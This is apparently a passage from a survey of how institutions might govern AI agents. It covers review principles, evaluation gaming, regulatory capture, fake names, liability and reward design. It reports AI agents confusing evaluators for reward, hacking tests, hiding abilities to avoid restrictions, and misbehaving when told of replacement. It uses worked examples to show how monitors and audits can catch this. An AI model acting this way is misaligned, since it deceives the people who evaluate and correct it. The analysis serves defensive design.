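Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions whose members are AI agents. He draws them mainly from research on how human communities manage shared resources and produce reliable knowledge, and illustrates them with scientific publishing by AI researchers.

| Principle | Application to AI researchers | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Operators earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others | Superficial reviews or traded favours |
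| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their authority by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors gather power |
| Different functions stay separate | Whether a paper is sound is a separate decision from how much attention it deserves | Poorer coordination |
| Judgements stay independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Agents that look different share errors |
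| Members can criticise and correct | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards | Strategic or pointless challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose the priorities and agents choose the methods | Narrow pursuit of measurable progress |
| The institution learns | Researchers compare groups of agents under different rules | Rules that work alone may clash |

These principles are hypotheses. Törnberg reports no experiments, but he suggests giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, then measuring what each group achieves and whether it stays within the limits people have set.

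He has also built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies the first five principles in the table. He discloses that he designed and runs it, so an independent test would be more convincing. The journal keeps its rules in numbered, machine-readable versions and records its decisions in a public log, so outsiders can see when a rule changed. This leaves open who may change a rule, which depends mostly on the two principles the journal does not yet apply, human direction and learning from experience.

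Törnberg uses the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between rules for everyday decisions and rules about who has authority to make them. In the software firm, an AI reviewer could add a test whenever it finds a new hack, but only people outside the coding team should be able to change who writes the tests or who reviews the reviewer. Törnberg also cites Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, who argued that governments should treat reforms as experiments. The firm could try a new rule on half of its teams and compare the results before extending it to the rest.

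### Agents that wear down the evaluation

People can repair a rule only while they can still tell that it has failed. Wang and Huang conjecture a Campbell regime in which agents degrade the evaluation itself, so this ability may decline. They suggest this might happen without any intent to deceive, because more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work that is harder to judge. Agents might also confuse the evaluator deliberately once that earns more reward than doing the work.

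A small example shows why a threshold could exist. Suppose an agent earns 2√e points for e units of real work and 0.2 points for each unit of effort spent confusing the evaluator. An extra unit of real work earns about 1/√e, which falls to 0.2 when e reaches 25. An agent with 16 units of effort does only real work, while one with 100 spends 25 on real work and 75 on confusing the evaluator. If the firm halves the gain from confusion to 0.1, the threshold rises from 25 to 100, so making an evaluation harder to confuse can matter more than broadening it.

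Wang and Huang also conjecture a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off. They have not proved either conjecture. A complete proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation only rises or only falls as capability grows, which they have not verified in general. If evaluators improve as quickly as agents do, there may be no threshold.

### Captured regulators

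The people who write the rules can come to serve those who must follow them, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them. Capture can happen without bribes, because a regulator may depend on an industry for information or hope to work in it later. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar weakness if they need the developer's permission to see a model or publish their findings.

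Suppose the head of engineering at the software firm decides which tests are faulty, and his bonus depends on his team's pass rate. The team's code fails 60 of 500 tests, of which 20 are faulty and 40 are fair but hard. Removing the faulty ones raises the pass rate from 88% to about 92%, and removing all 60 raises it to 100%. Each removal could look reasonable, because engineers make the same complaint about a hard test as about a faulty one. The firm should let him propose removals but give the decision to somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the pass rate.

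Even an impartial decision-maker can gradually weaken the rules, because agents complain about tests they fail but not about tests that are too easy. If agents contest 40 sound tests a month and the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of those appeals, the firm loses 24 sound tests a year without anyone intending it. The firm can counter this by paying someone to find and report tests that are too lenient.

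### Fast repair and stable rules

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers can change an AI system in days, while people and institutions take weeks, months or years to adapt. Agents could therefore exploit a loophole many times while a committee discusses it. But quick repairs are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the software firm's duty engineer can close a loophole in 2 days, with a 20% chance that the hasty rule rejects honest work and does 500 units of damage. A review board needs 30 days but has only a 2% chance of making the same mistake. The expected losses depend on how much damage the loophole does each day.

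| Daily cost of the loophole | Duty engineer decides | Review board decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 40 |
| 10 | 120 | 310 |

The engineer should act alone if the loophole costs more than about 3.2 a day, and should otherwise leave it to the board.

Frequent changes also discourage honest effort. Suppose an engineer must put in 6 units of effort to learn to meet a new standard, and then gains 1 unit of benefit for each month the standard lasts. If the standard has a 90% chance of surviving each month, it lasts ten months on average and the effort is worthwhile. If the chance is 80%, it lasts five months on average, and he does better to wait for the next standard. People may also stop cooperating with rules if they have no say in the changes. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an arrangement keeps working only while its members accept it as legitimate.

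The firm can avoid part of this trade-off by separating the power to suspend a measure from the power to rewrite it. Suspending a measure stops the reward for hacking at once, and the firm can easily reverse a mistaken suspension. Many people, and perhaps AI monitors, could hold the power to suspend. At OpenAI in July 2026, responders found the agents' message board before the intrusion, but no rule required anyone to stop the test. A wider power to suspend would have let them act before they fully understood what they had found.

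Rewriting the measure should take longer and involve people who gain nothing from the score. If the duty engineer has to write a temporary rule in the meantime, the firm can set a date by which the board must confirm, amend or remove it. The rule should stay in force until the board decides, because if it expired automatically, the loophole would reopen on a date that every agent could read in the rules.

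## Which safeguards fail when a member can be copied or retrained?

Employers, courts and markets rely on people having one identity, something to lose and fairly stable motives. A person who cheats cannot easily come back as somebody else, and a fine or dismissal hurts the person who cheated. The person or company running an AI agent can delete it and start a copy under a new name, and its developer can retrain it to behave differently. Reputation and punishment therefore work better when they apply to people or companies that outlast the agent.

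### Free names and forfeited deposits

Suppose an agent in an online market gains 10 by cheating once. Under a permanent name it would lose future business worth more than that, so it stays honest. If a new name is free, the agent can take the 10, drop the old name and start again. A deposit of at least 10, which the market keeps if the agent cheats, makes cheating unprofitable again, provided the market detects every case.

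If the market detects only one case in five, the deposit has to be 50. The market has to hold all of it in advance, because it cannot collect a fine from an agent that has vanished. Honest newcomers bear part of the cost. If borrowing 50 costs 5 a year, a newcomer that would earn only 4 a year in the market stays out, even if it would never cheat.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a large online community that has no deposits. In each round, members meet in random pairs. Two members who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. With permanent names, everyone can cooperate, because members punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, the community can still keep established members honest with each other by letting them cheat newcomers some of the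 time. An established member who cheats another and returns under a new name can then be cheated as a newcomer again.

If a share α of the members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, average earnings per round are about

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.95 when 10% leave and 0.86 when 25% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better if the community is large, members occasionally make mistakes and fewer than 30% leave each round. An AI agent that its operator creates for one task and then deletes falls outside this range. It is always a newcomer, so it never benefits from having paid its dues.

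An entry fee would also discourage members from changing names, and nobody would have to judge who had cheated. But a fee high enough to deter rich members would keep poorer ones out. Deposits have the same weakness, and someone has to decide when a member forfeits one.

Copies make it harder to set the deposit. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies at once, each of which could gain 10 by cheating. Separate deposits of 50 would tie up 50,000. A joint deposit of about 10,000 would be enough if the market confiscated all of it after a single proven case, because the market would almost certainly catch at least one of 1,000 cheating copies. This assumes the market has an independent chance of catching each copy. If all the copies use the same trick, it may miss every one. Joint deposits also magnify mistakes. If the market wrongly convicted 1% of honest copies, an honest operator would almost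 certainly lose the whole 10,000.

Friedman and Resnick propose a name that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues at most one name per person in each community. Members can stay anonymous because cryptography lets the intermediary sign a name without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. With AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue the name to the operator, so that all the operator's copies share one reputation. It would also have to check who owns each company, or an operator could get new names by setting up subsidiaries.

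### Several bids or votes from one operator

An operator with several names can also influence a decision unfairly without breaking any promise. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies an extension of the second-price auction to several goods, in which each winner pays the amount by which its bid makes the other bidders worse off.

To apply their numbers to computing time, suppose an operator wants two blocks and values each at 7. A rival would pay 12 for the pair but nothing for a single block. If the operator bids under one name, it wins both blocks and pays 12, the value the rival loses. Now suppose it bids under two names, each offering 7 for a different block. Without the first name's bid, the rival would win and gain 12. With that bid, the second name wins a block worth 7, so the first name pays the difference, 5. The second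 name pays 5 for the same reason, and the operator gets both blocks for 10.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that when bidders can bid on combinations of goods, no auction that always gives the goods to those who value them most is immune to false names. The auction in the example is safe in some cases, such as when it sells identical units and each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Using false names is easier than colluding because the bidder needs no partner.

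Majority voting also fails when a member can be copied. If nine reviewers vote on whether to release a program, an operator who registers ten more copies can decide alone. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, report an earlier finding that voting rules under which nobody gains by casting extra votes are unresponsive to what voters want. With two options, such a rule could follow a unanimous vote but would have to toss a coin whenever voters disagreed. That finding assumes that extra votes are free. If each one has a cost, a suitable rule for two options becomes almost certain to pick the majority's choice as the number of voters grows.

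A firm that knows who runs each agent can allow one vote per operator. It should also treat misconduct reports from one operator's agents as coming from a single source. Otherwise, if a reputation rule checks every newcomer's first report, an agent that can create new names at will can make an unlimited number of accusations that must be checked.

### Who pays when an AI agent does harm?

An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so a fine deters harm only if it falls on somebody who can change what the agent does. Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations accountable for the agents they operate, with records of what each agent did and which model it used. His journal for AI researchers applies this rule to the operators who submit work.

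Some operators cannot pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this affects the care people take. Suppose an AI agent might cause damage of 1,000, and a precaution that costs its operator 30 cuts the chance from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents 50 in damage on average, so it is worth taking. But an operator with assets of 400 can lose no more than 400, so the precaution saves that operator only 20 on average. The operator therefore has no reason to pay 30 for it.

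The liability rule also affects which operators find the precaution worthwhile. If operators must pay for any damage, it is worthwhile only for those with assets of at least 600. If they pay only when they failed to take the precaution, assets of 300 are enough, because taking it removes any risk of having to pay. In Shavell's general model, the second rule also works better when people have limited assets. However, it requires a court to know what precautions the operator should have taken, which may be difficult with a new technology.

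A principal could require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Suppose an insurer covers the whole 1,000 and charges 50 to operators who take the precaution and 100 to those who don't. The precaution costs 30 and lowers the premium by 50, so operators gain by taking it. If the insurer cannot tell who takes it, everyone pays the same premium and nobody gains by being careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, distinguishes these two cases and warns that either an asset or an insurance requirement can exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities. An insurer of AI agents might be better able to tell who takes the precaution, because it could test a copy of the agent before setting the premium.

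Operators can also limit their liability by running each agent through a separate company with few assets. Making the parent company liable would prevent this.

It is less clear when the developer should pay instead. Suppose a behavior learned in training costs each of 1,000 operators $10, and the developer could remove it for $500. No operator would pay $500 to avoid a $10 loss, but a developer liable for the full $10,000 would fix the problem. But if the damage happened because one operator gave its agent access to customer records the agent didn't need, making the developer pay would give that operator no reason to be more careful. Records of permissions and model versions help a court tell these cases apart.

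### Records that expire with the model

Retraining can make a good record misleading. Suppose the software firm thoroughly audits 300 pieces of work by an AI agent and finds no hacks. It can be about 95% confident that the agent hacks less than 1% of the time on similar work. But an update may change the agent's behavior even if its name stays the same, so the old audits are weak evidence about the new version.

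Promises of future rewards also become less effective. An engineer may work honestly this year to earn a promotion next year, but the developer may have replaced an AI model by then. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats replacement as the case where an agent gives no weight to its future, so the threat of losing future rewards does not deter it.

The firm should therefore keep a separate record for each combination of model version, instructions and tools, and audit more heavily after any of these changes. It can have the new version repeat old tasks to see which results still hold. Unlike punishing a person, retraining can correct every copy at once, including those that nobody caught.

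### Do AI agents respond to rewards?

A reward in training changes an AI agent's model, whether or not the agent wants the reward. A promise of points or money during a task is only text to the agent, and affects it only if it has learned to act on such promises or if the reward changes what it can do.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* compared the effects of promises and resources in 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks. Wording about incentives had no detectable effect on the agents' success rate (p = 0.62), though an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. Better resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This improvement does not show that the agents worked harder to earn a reward.

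Other evidence suggests that models choose consistently enough for incentives to be useful. Bergemann and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT models often passed standard tests of consistency when dividing resources. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models chose more consistently between pairs of options. For example, a larger model that preferred A to B and B to C was more likely to prefer A to C. But a consistent agent may still be indifferent to the reward on offer. Bergemann and colleagues also acknowledge that the preferences researchers measure can depend on the prompt.

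Presentation also affects how models behave. *GT-HARMBENCH* found that they cooperated more in games with a story than in the same games without one. A principal can therefore learn more from what agents do under real consequences than from how they respond to a description of those consequences.

An institution that announces an agent's replacement as a punishment could provoke misconduct rather than deter it. Rauba and colleagues describe simulated tests by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers misbehaved when they learned that they were about to be replaced, or when their goals conflicted with the organisation's. Quietly withdrawing an agent's permissions may be safer.

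### Why rewards are not unlimited

Some mechanisms that Bergemann and colleagues propose rely on free and unlimited rewards and penalties. A developer can write any number into a reward function, but a larger number does not always affect the model more.

One common training method compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose nine of ten attempts earn 8 and the tenth is a hack that earns a penalty. After this adjustment the hack scores −3 and each of the others scores about 0.33, whether the penalty was 10 or 10 million.

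A huge penalty can also hide differences between honest attempts. If some of the nine attempts pass eight tests and others pass nine, the extra test is worth about 0.18 after the adjustment with a penalty of 10, but only about 0.003 with a penalty of 1,000. The model still learns to avoid the hack, but it learns almost nothing about doing the task better from comparing the honest attempts. Without the adjustment, an enormous penalty could change the model enough to damage unrelated abilities, so developers often limit the size of each change.

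Proofs that rely on very large rewards may therefore have little bearing on training. Peer prediction, for example, needs a very large multiplier when reviewers hold almost the same beliefs. If training rescales the total reward, the multiplier mainly makes every other part of the reward count for less. Random variation in the scores could then obscure the small advantage of honesty unless the developer uses very many examples.

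Making an action impossible is the closest practical equivalent to an infinite penalty. If an AI agent cannot write to the folder containing the tests, the firm doesn't have to decide how much to penalise it for changing them. This works only for actions that the firm can identify in advance and block without preventing useful work.

### Replaying work and comparing copies

Investigators can also rerun a copy of an AI agent to test why it hacked, which they cannot do with a person. Suppose an agent stored test answers in a task where a necessary file was missing. The firm could restore the agent to the moment before it did so, then run the task 100 times with the file and 100 times without it. If the agent hacks in 3 runs with the file and 40 without it, the missing file is probably a major cause.

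To replay an agent's actions, the firm has to save the model version, the agent's instructions and everything the agent had read. Replay becomes less reliable if the agent used websites that have since changed or worked with other agents whose behaviour the firm cannot reproduce. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test.

Copies can also help the firm detect an agent that hides its abilities. The firm could tell one group of copies that a high score will lead to tighter restrictions, and not mention restrictions to another group. If the first group solves 48% of the tasks and the second solves 80%, the first group is probably holding back. Equal scores are weaker evidence of honesty, because both groups might suspect that restrictions will follow and hold back equally.

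Törnberg suggests testing combinations of rules on matched groups of agents. Human institutions usually differ in their members, resources and history as well as their rules, so it is hard to tell what caused a result. Suppose the software firm gives four identical groups of AI agents the same tasks and finds these rates of hacking.

| | No right of appeal | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **No audits** | 30% | 28% |
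| **Random audits** | 20% | 8% |

Appeals reduce hacking by 12 percentage points with audits but by only 2 without them, so if the firm had tested appeals only without audits, it might have abandoned them. Törnberg also recommends deliberately trying to exploit the rules and looking for practices that they don't mention, such as agents trading favourable reviews.

Testing many copies can make these results look more general than they are. Testing 1,000 copies of one model is more like testing one person 1,000 times than testing 1,000 people. In the market experiment on collusion, for example, the written ban seemed to backfire with one model but not overall. The firm should repeat its tests with several models and after each major update. If people will work under the same rules, it also needs to test the rules on people, whom it can assign to groups at random but cannot copy.
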